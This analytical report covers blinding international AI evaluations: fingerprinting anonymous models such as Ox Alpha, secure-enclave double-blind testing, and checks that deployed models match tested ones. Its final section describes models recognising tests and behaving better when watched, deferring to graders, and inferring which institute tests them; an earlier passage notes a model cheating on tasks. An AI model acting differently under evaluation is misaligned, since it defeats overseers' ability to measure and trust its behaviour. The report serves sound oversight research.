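A z-score of 0 means the result matches the known pass rate exactly. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 is a failure. The allowed spread has to cover random error, or honest institutes will fail. If each institute draws its own 200 tasks from a larger pool and the known pass rate is 40%, the random error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the agency allows another 2 points for legitimate differences in settings, the spread is √(3.5² + 2²), or about 4 points.

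One control model can show that an institute is inaccurate, but national bias requires a pair. The agency could send out two models that both have a known score of 40%, and describe one as coming from Norland and the other as coming from Sudland. Invented results might look like this:

| Institute | Model labelled as Norland's | z | Model labelled as Sudland's | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 54% | +3.5 | 36% | −1.0 |
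| Sudland | 41% | +0.25 | 38% | −0.5 |

Norland's institute gave its supposed home model 18 points more than the supposed rival. For two equally good models, the standard error of that gap is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sudland's gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The agency would have missed Norland's gap if it had looked only at each institute's average, because Norland's average was 45%, well within the limits. In the next round the agency should swap the labels, in case one of the models suits Norland's methods.

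Planted flaws allow a similar comparison. Suppose Norland's institute finds the flaw in 9 of 10 models with a Sudland label and in 4 of 10 with a Norland label. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, so the agency would need more models, or several rounds, before it accused anyone of bias. Making 20 convincing control models a year would be expensive.

Control models would also have to resemble the real ones closely. The agency would probably build them from open-weight models, which are weaker than the best closed ones, and an institute might be fair to a minor model but not to a rival's flagship. Testers might also recognise a retrained copy of Llama from its first few answers. Once they realise that a model is a control, they will take unusual care with it, as laboratories do in an announced proficiency test.

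## Whether a frontier model can be made anonymous

Blind grading and unmarked control models work only if testers don't know which model they have. Testers may be able to identify a model by fingerprinting it, using its answers or technical traces left by its operator. In August 2026 a developer released a strong model anonymously, and many programmers tried to find out who had made it. Their attempts are the closest thing so far to a field test of whether a frontier model's identity can be hidden.

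### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to models from many companies. It accepted text, images and video, and could take in about a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read) at once. OpenRouter's product page, *Ox Alpha*, attributes it to an outside provider "who has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the provider kept every prompt, so users had a practical reason to want its name.

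Such releases are fairly common. Xi's *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) counted 20 from nine companies in 2025 and 2026, including early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Large 3.

Users asked Ox Alpha for its name about 300 times, and none of the answers was credible. Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, instead used two kinds of evidence that don't depend on the model identifying itself.

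Xi started with the settings that OpenRouter publishes for every model. Of the 422 entries in its catalogue on 23 August, 48 had the same context window as Ox Alpha, exactly 1,048,576 tokens. Six of those also had the same limit on the length of an answer. Matching the settings for step-by-step reasoning as well left three, and matching the types of input left one. The three were apparently Ox Alpha itself, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and a label for the latest GLM model. GLM-5.3 did not publicly accept video, so the last entry left was probably Ox Alpha's own, and the useful result was the shortlist of six.

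The second kind of evidence was token counts. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and different model families usually have different tokenizers. Providers charge by the token, so they report a count with each answer:

reported tokens = tokens in the operator's hidden instructions + tokens in the user's text

If two models have the same tokenizer, they split a text into the same number of tokens, so the difference between their reported counts is constant however long the text is. Ox Alpha's count was exactly 75 tokens higher than those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on every text that Xi compared, short or long, Chinese or English. He left out texts for which Ox Alpha's count changed between identical requests.

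Without the long texts, Xi would have accepted three false matches along with the two true ones. On short questions, an unrelated model, Step 3.7 Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens, and two others differed by a nearly constant amount. Across the full set of texts, the difference for Step 3.7 Flash ranged from 69 to 77 tokens.

Z.ai identified itself as the developer on 26 August. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the release, and TechNode reported that the company had confirmed Ox Alpha was part of its GLM series. Xi had correctly inferred the family and version line but had not predicted the Flash variant, which has a new architecture. When he repeated his measurements on the public model, the difference was still 75 tokens. The public model also readily identified itself as Z.ai's GLM, so the operator had evidently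 suppressed the name during the preview.

### How far the Ox Alpha result generalises

Xi, the sole author, has one confirmed blind identification. He did not deposit a prediction before the reveal, so the claim depends on dated files he kept himself. He also ran an easier test on ten anonymous releases whose makers are now known, checking whether the published settings matched the real model's official ones. Seven matched exactly, two differed by about 0.1%, and one matched in part.

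In other cases his method gave weak answers or none. He examined three withdrawn models using only their published settings. One tentative identification was right, another is unconfirmed, and he declined to guess the identity of the third, Aurora, because too many models share its context window of 128,000 tokens. Another model, Big Pickle, had been anonymous for more than eight months when he wrote. He had no usable token counts for it and could only suggest two GLM models, with low to medium confidence. Withholding a few technical details may therefore keep a model anonymous for a long time.

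Token counts are also less reliable in general than they were for Ox Alpha. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, used 12 pairs of models to set a threshold for deciding whether two models belong to the same family, and it sorted all 12 correctly. On 12 new pairs, Chen could measure only six, mainly because providers limited his requests or omitted the counts. The method recognised two of the four same-family pairs, and one of those it missed consisted of two versions of DeepSeek V4. It correctly rejected both unrelated pairs, but two is a tiny sample. A constant difference between two models' token counts is good evidence that they share a tokenizer, but it doesn't prove that one company made both, since anyone can build on published weights. Two models may also come from the same developer even if the difference varies.

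### Identifying a model from its words

An agency could hide settings and token counts from its testers fairly easily. Hiding the style and content of the answers is much harder.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, trained a program to recognise 42 model versions from their replies to eight questions. Some questions were about the model's training, and others provoked a refusal, because models phrase their refusals differently. The program was right 95% of the time, and 90% with three questions. It worked even when the model ran under hidden instructions that the program had not been trained on. Asking a model for its name was less reliable, since Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models named DeepMind as its developer.

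Testers can identify a model without asking it odd questions. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used a few turns of ordinary conversation, such as a customer service exchange, to identify which of six models was speaking. Their program used word choice, punctuation and sentence length, and it could usually tell a large model from a small one in the same family. Most of the six models were small, and none was at the frontier.

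Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers. He gave 94 models prompts such as "Name a smell" and counted each model's answers. Most models say "lavender", but one that says "petrichor" tends to say it again. To identify an unknown model, he added up the log probabilities of its answers under each known model and picked the model with the highest total. Accuracy rose from 28% with five questions to 54.5% with ten and 92.5% with forty. He also tested ten models on another company's servers under code names and recorded his guesses before looking at the key. With the full set of questions, all ten guesses were right.

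| Study | What the identifier saw | Known candidates | Correct | What it needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Replies to 8 chosen questions | 42 | 95% | Replies from every candidate under 75 different set-ups |
| White and colleagues | A few turns of conversation | 6 | 98% | Roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions |
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 | 92.5% | Repeated answers from every candidate to the same questions |

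### A model that nobody has seen before

All three studies had samples from every candidate (last column of the table), so the program only had to find the best match. This is the main limit on these results, because a government would often want to test a model before its release, when outsiders have no samples of it.

Pasquini and colleagues came closest to testing this. When they left each model out of the training in turn, accuracy fell to 81%, even though the program still had a stored sample of the missing model to compare with. Without a sample, it could only detect that the model was new, which it did about 82% of the time. Xi later put the same eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, three times each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the answer changed between identical runs, and neither the refusals nor the format of the answers distinguished the two versions.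 Xi did not retrain the program on newer models, so his result shows that an old fingerprinting tool goes out of date, but a new one might still work.

But a new model is usually related to existing ones. Analysts could trace Ox Alpha because GLM-5.3 was already public. Parikh's method can also find related models. It showed that Palmyra X5, from the American company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, which suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one.

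White and colleagues also built a tool that needs no samples from the model being identified. It compares two conversations and estimates whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a true match above a false one, was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with fifty (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Most of this evidence concerns telling different instructions apart on the same model, which is harder than telling models apart.

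Because testers need samples to identify a model, a national institute would most easily recognise its own country's model, which is also the one it has most reason to favour. Norland's institute probably has years of logs from Larch's predecessors and may have early access to Larch itself. It has far less material on Rowan, especially if Sudland's developer restricts access. A first model from a new company would be the hardest to identify, although testers might still do so by elimination.

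### Version, developer and country

An agency might hide a model's exact version, its developer or the developer's country, and it may achieve one of these without the others. Xi found Ox Alpha's developer but not its version. In Parikh's experiment, a program working from 40 answers chose the wrong model 7.5% of the time, but in about half of those cases it still chose one from the right family. A tester who wants to favour their own country's models doesn't need to know the version, and often doesn't need to know the developer.

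A few clues are enough to identify a developer. Suppose six developers are equally likely to have made an anonymous model, so the odds on any one of them are 1 to 5. Testers notice a clue, such as an unusual error message, that is 20 times more likely to appear if one particular company made the model than if any of the others did. The odds on that company become 20 to 5, a probability of 80%. A second clue of equal strength raises the odds to 400 to 5, or 98.8%, and a third raises them to 8,000 to 5, or over 99.9%.

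This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* listed matching token counts and a shared error code, 1214, among the signs pointing to Z.ai. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* added similar video processing, nearly identical replies and the company's habit of testing models under "Alpha" code names. The error code and the video processing could both come from the same serving software, which another company might also use. Three clues that always occur together count as one, so the probability stays at 80%.

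Testers need even less evidence to infer a model's country than its developer. Suppose three of the six developers are from Norland and three from Sudland, and a clue is 20 times as likely to appear with any Sudland model as with any Norland model. The odds that the model is from Sudland are then 60 to 3, a probability of 95%, while the probability for each Sudland company is only 32%. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had made Ox Alpha, which actually came from another company in the same country.

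Some of the strongest clues to a model's identity are part of what the agency wants to measure. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 was so far ahead on one set of hacking tasks that anyone who saw its score without a name could have narrowed it down to very few models. The agency can't disguise such a score without spoiling the result, just as the IAEA can't remove the isotopes from a uranium sample.

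Political answers can also reveal a model's origin. A model that refuses to discuss Taiwan's status, or gives Beijing's position as fact, probably has a Chinese developer. The agency can reduce this problem by putting political questions in a separate test with separate graders, so that the people grading chemistry or hacking never see them. A grader who recognises Chinese habits in a model could also penalise an American company by mistake. Palmyra X5, made by the American company Writer, resembles a Chinese model, and according to Parikh, Writer has named the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the base of X5's successor.

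### What each remedy does to the test

Parikh's results show that even one-word answers can identify a model, so restricting the format of answers to remove style does not guarantee anonymity. His questions had no correct answer, though, so the choice of word could depend largely on each model's habits. A multiple-choice question with one right answer probably reveals less, because good models mostly choose the same letter. But this format severely limits what can be tested, since nobody can judge a long piece of software or a plan for an experiment from a single letter.

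Hidden instructions that change a model's manner make it only slightly harder to identify. In Parikh's tests, the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and an invented persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. With 31 questions asked four times each, the method still identified 91 to 94% of the models. Such instructions may also change the behaviour that the agency is testing.

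Showing testers only whether each attempt passed or failed hides all of the model's text from them. This works well when a program can check the answers, but in those cases a grader's prejudice could have little effect on the marks even without blinding. The totals may still identify a very strong model. The testers would also lose the transcripts, which they need to find broken tasks and cheating. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on its staff noticing that the model had cheated, and a list of passes and failures would not have shown the cheating.

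Rewriting a model's answers with a second model only partly hides which model wrote them. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, report that it made models harder to identify while preserving the quality of the text. When White and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase every reply, the AUC of their matching tool fell by 0.10, but it was back at 0.94 when the tool had ten pairs of conversations to work with. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers could still tell models apart after another model had paraphrased their answers, translated them into Chinese or summarised them, so the models evidently differ in content as well as wording.

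Rewriting can also distort the test results. The second model might correct a mistake, leave out a dangerous detail, break working code, or refuse to rewrite the text. If it comes from one of the competing countries, it could introduce the bias that the agency is trying to remove. An agency that uses this method should have separate graders mark a sample of answers in both versions, to see whether rewriting changes the marks.

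Pasquini and colleagues tried a more selective defence. When an answer mentioned the model's name or contained a standard refusal, they replaced it with a fixed sentence or another model's answer. This cut the accuracy of their identification program by more than half, but accuracy returned to nearly its original level when they switched to other types of question. An agency could safely delete names, but it couldn't replace refusals in a test of safeguards, because refusals are what the test measures.

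Technical traces are easier to deal with. The agency can route every request through its own server, give all models the same error messages, and withhold settings and token counts. It could also report false token counts. In one of Xi's experiments, a service that claimed to offer GLM-5.3 ran a Kimi model and forged its token counts. The service passed the token test, and Xi detected the deception only because the model's answers identified its real maker. To hide differences in speed, the server could hold back each answer until a fixed time had passed. This is practical for short questions, but at one minute per step, a single attempt at a 500-step agent task would take more than eight hours.

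Testers do need some of that information. They use token counts to check that each model had the same budget, and the size of the context window to work out how much material they can supply. The agency could set a common limit and show the detailed counts only to auditors, but a limit low enough for every model would disadvantage those that handle long documents well.

Decoys are extra models that the agency mixes in under code names. They help when testers know from the news that a particular model is due for testing, because the next code name may belong to a different model. They do little against strong fingerprints. If decoys double the number of equally likely developers from six to twelve, a tester with one clue of the kind described above can be 65% sure of the developer instead of 80%, but a tester with three clues can still be 99.9% sure. Testers may also recognise older decoys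 and conclude that the unfamiliar model is the new one. A good decoy would have to be about as capable as the model it protects, and no such decoy exists for the best model in the world. Each decoy also requires another evaluation.

The most promising arrangement is to separate the operators who run the model from the graders who mark its answers. The operators know which model it is, so they can use the developer's recommended settings and look into technical faults. The graders receive answers from several models in random order, without names or technical data, and can't ask the models their own questions. The agency should avoid giving one grader many answers that the grader knows came from the same model. In Parikh's experiment, a program identified the model correctly 28% of the time from five answers and 92.5% of the time from forty. Long answers reveal more than single words, so those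 figures are only a rough guide. Graders should also work on the agency's computers, where they can't paste an answer into a fingerprinting tool.

This arrangement protects scoring but not elicitation, because an operator who knows the model's name can still put less effort into testing a rival's model. Having a second institute elicit the same model separately guards against this better than a more elaborate disguise.

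### Asking testers to guess

An agency can check whether its blinding worked by asking graders to guess the developer and country. Each grader guesses after marking a batch and before discussing it with anyone, giving reasons and a level of confidence. The agency records the guesses before it reveals the names.

Suppose an evaluating body collects 60 guesses about which of six developers made a model, with each developer equally common in the sample. Luck alone would make about 10 of them right, and 16 or more only about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the guesses are reasonably independent. If all 60 concern one model and the evaluators have heard the same rumour about it, they should count as a single guess.

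The share of correct guesses can also hide what is going on. Imagine that graders judge 30 answers from Larch and 30 from Rowan:

| | Grader guesses Norland | Grader guesses Sudland | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Graders who recognise the models** | | | 48 of 60 |
| Larch (Norland) | 24 | 6 | |
| Rowan (Sudland) | 6 | 24 | |
| **Graders who mostly guess Norland** | | | 33 of 60 |
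| Larch (Norland) | 24 | 6 | |
| Rowan (Sudland) | 21 | 9 | |

Both groups identified Larch 24 times out of 30. Only the first group could tell the models apart, because the second guessed "Larch" almost as often when the model was Rowan. An agency that tested only Larch would have thought both groups equally good at recognising it.

The agency should also compare the marks with the guesses. If graders gave Rowan's answers lower marks when they thought the model was foreign, that belief may have lowered the marks. But graders may instead have assumed that a poor answer must come from the rival. Asking graders to guess before they mark would help to separate the two explanations, although it would also encourage them to think about nationality while they work.

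People's wrong guesses don't prove that a blind is secure. Shortly before Z.ai came forward, Business Today's *What is Ox Alpha?* reported that many people suspected a GLM model while others pointed to Microsoft. Analysts had already published matching token counts. An agency should therefore also hire specialists to attack the blind with the best available tools, using the same material its graders will see. If they can name the developer, the agency shouldn't describe the grading as blind.

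### Anonymous entries on leaderboards

Anonymity can also help developers mislead the public. On the popular leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. This large-scale identity blinding should reduce the effect of a famous name on the voting.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies enter several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta entered 27 such versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google entered 10 during the same study period. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this interest.

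Choosing the best of several entries inflates the score even if the entries are identical. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about ±21 points, so chance easily explains the gap. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score on average about 22 points (two standard errors) above its true level.

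Real differences between versions increase the gain. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A company can reasonably release its best version, but the score used to choose that version will usually overstate how good it is. How much companies gained in practice is uncertain. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 versions in another.

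"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private entries, for instance three at a time for each company. An international agency could also register every submission under a permanent code before testing starts. When it reveals the names, it would publish all the results, including the scores of versions that the developer has dropped. If a developer wants to choose between versions, the agency could remove the advantage of a lucky first result by testing the chosen version again on new tasks and reporting only the second score as its estimate of the model's ability.

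The agency would also need to check that the version it tested is the one on sale, and fingerprinting can help with this. Parikh examined 96 services that offered well-known open models, and 92 of them matched the model they advertised. One service that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. After revealing the names, the agency could put the same questions to the public version and compare its answers with those it stored during the test.

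## Hiding the test from the developer and from the model

Comparing a public model's answers with stored ones can show that it behaves like the model an agency tested, but not that the two are identical. A secure enclave can give stronger proof. It is an area of a processor that encrypts its contents against whoever operates the machine and can prove what software it is running. The same hardware can hide test questions from a developer, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators test one of its models this way. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. But the evaluators knew they were testing Google's Gemini, so this secrecy would not have stopped a tester who wanted Gemini to do badly.

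### Why each side holds back

When evaluators test a closed model over the internet, its developer receives their questions as plain text. The developer might train on them deliberately, or keep them by accident and train on them later. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this risk as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark and not the fully hidden ones. A government institute's questions about hacking may also contain secrets that could do harm if leaked.

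The evaluators could avoid the risk by running the model themselves, but developers rarely hand over weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Google pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

Bucknall and colleagues say a model's owner and its evaluator have a mutual privacy problem when each requires something the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator needs to run weights that the owner wants to hide, while the owner wants to inspect test code that could reveal the evaluator's methods.

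### How the enclave works

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that should let both sides keep their secrets:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One party starts an enclave, usually on a cloud service. The processor creates a new encryption key, uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory chips could not read them.
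3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The processor signs the list of hashes, which makes an attestation: a signed statement of exactly which software is running. Each party supplies a random number for the statement, so nobody can pass off an old one as new, and compares the hashes with those it expects.
4. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer and the evaluator use it to set up encrypted connections for the weights and prompts, which only that enclave can decrypt.
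5. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients that the parties agreed on, and shuts down.

Step 5 is necessary because enclaves were invented to protect one customer from an untrustworthy cloud company, but here two customers also need protection from each other. Hardware that works correctly would still run a program that copied the prompts and sent them to Google. The parties could rule this out by reading all the code, but some of it contains trade secrets.

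The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data over the network. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that the model's code can't send the prompts out, without learning how the model works.

The party that hosts the enclave gets only one extra power, the ability to switch it off. But either side can block a test by refusing to approve the other's code. A developer could use this to obstruct a rival country's institute while quickly approving tests from its own country. An agency should therefore log every request, how long the response took and the reason for any refusal.

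### From five rows of data to a Google model

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. In place of confidential material, it used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

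The 2026 pilot used material that its owners did want to protect. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, took prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff graded. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate test, with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either test.

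| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Evaluators | UK AISI, with OpenMined | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Hardware | AMD processor and Nvidia H100 | Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 |
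| Code | Model's architecture fully visible | Some of Google's code hidden and not fully checked |

The 2024 trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. The pilot showed that Google's lawyers and security staff would accept the arrangement for a commercial model, which may have been the harder step.

The Gemini test produced no public evidence about the model's safety. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a score. An international agency would have to agree before the test on what it could publish, because an enclave can keep embarrassing results secret as well as the prompts.

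AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, although several, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free. The technical report's 30 authors all belong to organisations that took part, and half list Google as an affiliation. They discuss the pilot's weaknesses openly, but the report describes no attempt by an outside team to break the system.

### Where the pilot fell short

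Trask and colleagues found it too difficult to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, so some of Google's own code remained, and not all of it could be inspected in step 5. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Confidence that the prompts stayed secret therefore depended partly on trusting Google, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

The attestation had a similar gap. A hash is useful only if the person who receives it knows which software should produce it. Ideally, anyone can build the software from its public source code and get the same hash. The operating system in Google's enclave is open source and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because that requires private signing keys. They have to rely on Google's published hashes and an outside check of its build process.

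Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to certify that the enclave was genuine, because its services also signed and verified the attestation report. An agency could reduce this reliance on Google by hosting the enclave with a different cloud company and verifying the chip manufacturer's signature itself.

Scale is another obstacle. Google described Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates its preview to more than a year before the pilot. The model fitted on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Such a processor holds at most 40 billion parameters in the common two-byte format. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 of these processors for its weights alone, and the connections between them would also need encryption. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between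 processors in a large cluster might also leak information about a model.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing below 5%, though the figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the processor. They see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which could be a serious problem for elicitation. If testers revised their code 50 times and each approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, the approvals alone would take more than 22 hours. The parties could avoid most of this delay by approving one general program that passes prompts to the model and returns a limited number of encrypted answers.

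### What a rival state would have to trust

An enclave could ease the problem behind the US Senate's condition on chemical samples, because a foreign institute could test a model without its weights leaving the country. Singapore's institute tested an American model this way. But Singapore and the United States are on good terms, and the safeguards need to work between countries that are not.

Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. A commercial customer can reasonably consider this unlikely. A Chinese institute using the pilot's set-up would depend on American companies for the cloud, the main processor and the graphics processor, and might fear that the US government could press all three to cooperate. An American developer would have similar fears about putting its weights on a machine in Beijing,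 where the host could tamper with the hardware for as long as it liked.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can fully inspect the lowest layer of the chip's software, because it is closed. Trask and colleagues argue that every customer gets the same version, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. This offers some reassurance about a dishonest cloud company, but less about an intelligence service, which, if it knew of a flaw in every chip, could exploit it only in the few tests worth spying on.

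A state that broke the enclave could read the test prompts. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could also forge an attestation and substitute a more cautious model, while the foreign testers believed they had verified the right one. A forged attestation would be worse for the agency than none, because the agency would stop looking for other evidence.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a treaty. They judged that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They expected that in one to four years the technology would be ready to check that a deployed model is the one that was tested, but they were unsure whether it would need new chips. They wrote that reliable evaluations of this kind could take several years if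 existing hardware has flaws that nobody can repair.

The 2026 pilot showed that the method works between cooperating partners, but it doesn't refute that judgment, because Scher and Thiergart were concerned with opponents who want to cheat. Scher and Thiergart suggest alternatives that need less trust in the chip, including a data centre that both sides consider secure, and inspectors who watch the developer run the tests. They also discuss a tamper-proof enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone opened it. Until such hardware exists, rival institutes could use enclaves for prompts that are expensive to replace but not dangerous, and keep state secrets out of them.

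### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer may be tempted to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a model's commercial usefulness can conflict with its performance in an evaluation. For example, a model that refuses every doubtful request might do very well in a safety test but annoy customers.

Enclaves offer a direct way to detect a switch. Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the weights and the code that runs them, once during the evaluation and again when the developer deploys the model, to see whether the hashes match. Trask and colleagues don't discuss whether the weights in their pilot were the ones that Google's customers use, so the pilot is not an example of this check.

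Even storing the same model in a more compact format changes its hash, so the model would fail the check. Developers often modify models between outside testing and release, so many honest developers would fail too. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of each change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. An agency could also register several versions of each model and retest any version it had not seen.

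A matching hash also doesn't show what servers outside the scheme are running. Suppose Larch's developer sends 5% of its customers' requests to an unregistered version. If the agency poses as an ordinary customer and checks the attestation of 59 randomly chosen connections, it has a 95% chance of reaching that version at least once, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95. The developer can avoid detection if it recognises the agency's account and sends all of that account's requests to the registered version.

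Proving a model's identity conflicts with hiding it. If a public register links each hash to a product, a tester who sees the hash can look up the name. If the model's weights are published, the tester can download the file, compute its hash and compare the two. The software can also reveal the developer. In the pilot, the attested software included Google's system for running Gemini. But if the agency withholds this information from the testers, they can't check what they are testing.

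### A neutral key-holder

A neutral office could let evaluators confirm which version of a model they are testing without learning its name. This is a proposed design rather than current practice. It builds on a suggestion by Bucknall and colleagues to give each version an arbitrary code that identifies it without revealing anything about it.

1. Each developer loads its model into an enclave, which computes one hash covering the weights, the serving software and any safety filters. Only the key-holder receives this hash.
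2. The key-holder gives the model a random code, say M-417. As in the commit-then-reveal method for graders, it publishes the code with a salted hash, one that mixes a secret random number with the model's own hash.
3. Each participating state appoints a verifier who takes no part in testing or grading. The verifiers examine the full attestation and tell their institutes only whether the enclave is genuine and keeps prompts secret.
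4. The institutes test M-417 through the key-holder's server and commit to their scores.
5. The key-holder publishes the name, the original hash and the secret number. Anyone can now check them against the entry from step 2.
6. The developer runs its public service in enclaves as well, and the agency compares their hashes with the one from the test.

The published entry prevents anyone from switching the names later, but the names could still leak. The verifiers know them and work for the same governments as the testers, so one phone call could undo the blinding, much as the photographs did at Sochi. The agency could avoid this by running every model on the same approved software, so that the attestation no longer reveals the developer. Google had difficulty adapting even a small model to open-source code, which suggests that this would take a lot of engineering.

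The key-holder would be an obvious target for spies and bribes. An agency could split the list of names between two offices in rival states, encrypted so that neither could read it alone. It would still need to separate operators from graders, because encryption can't stop someone from identifying a model by its answers.

### When the model recognises the test

The model may also need blinding, since it may behave better when it recognises a test. The Information reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model more likely than its predecessors to mention that it was being tested. If such models act differently during tests, developers could release them with undesirable tendencies that nobody has seen.

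A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so how often it mentions tests is only a rough measure of how often it recognises them. It might also mention a test and still behave as usual. To measure the effect on behaviour, testers have to compare how the model behaves on the same task with and without the clues that it is being tested.

A related experiment by the evaluation company Apollo Research suggests that training can make models defer more to whoever grades them. According to MINT Research, Apollo examined intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later one did so 87% of the time. The experiment measured deference to a grader in one scenario, not recognition of a test. But a model that defers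 to graders may change its behaviour once it recognises a test.

Models may also identify who is testing them. In one exercise, an agent in a UK AISI test environment worked out the institute's name from traces in the network settings. In principle, a model could therefore behave differently for different countries' institutes.

This complicates duplicate testing. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test questions, then

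measured rate = *r* × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − *r*) × rate in ordinary use

Suppose Larch complies with 20% of dangerous requests in ordinary use but only 5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the questions at both institutes as tests, both will measure 6.5%, far below the rate in ordinary use.

The results can also look like national bias. Suppose Larch recognises 90% of the Norland institute's questions as tests but only 30% of the Sudland institute's, which look more like real requests. Rowan complies with 12% of dangerous requests whether or not it recognises them as tests.

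| | Larch | Rowan | Model that appears safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's institute | 6.5% | 12% | Larch |
| Sudland's institute | 15.5% | 12% | Rowan |
| Ordinary use | 20% | 12% | Rowan |

Each institute seems to favour its own country's model, although both are honest. Comparing the gaps between the models normally cancels out an institute's general strictness, but here it gives a difference of 9 points, which wrongly suggests national bias. To find the real cause, the agency could have the institutes exchange questions. If Larch also scores low when the Sudland institute uses Norland's questions, the questions are responsible and not the Norland testers.

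An enclave does not hide a test from the model, which has to read the decrypted prompt to answer it. It may even make the test easier to recognise, because the lack of an internet connection is good evidence to an agent that it is being tested. The agency could make its questions look more natural by sending them through the developer's ordinary service, but then the developer could read them.

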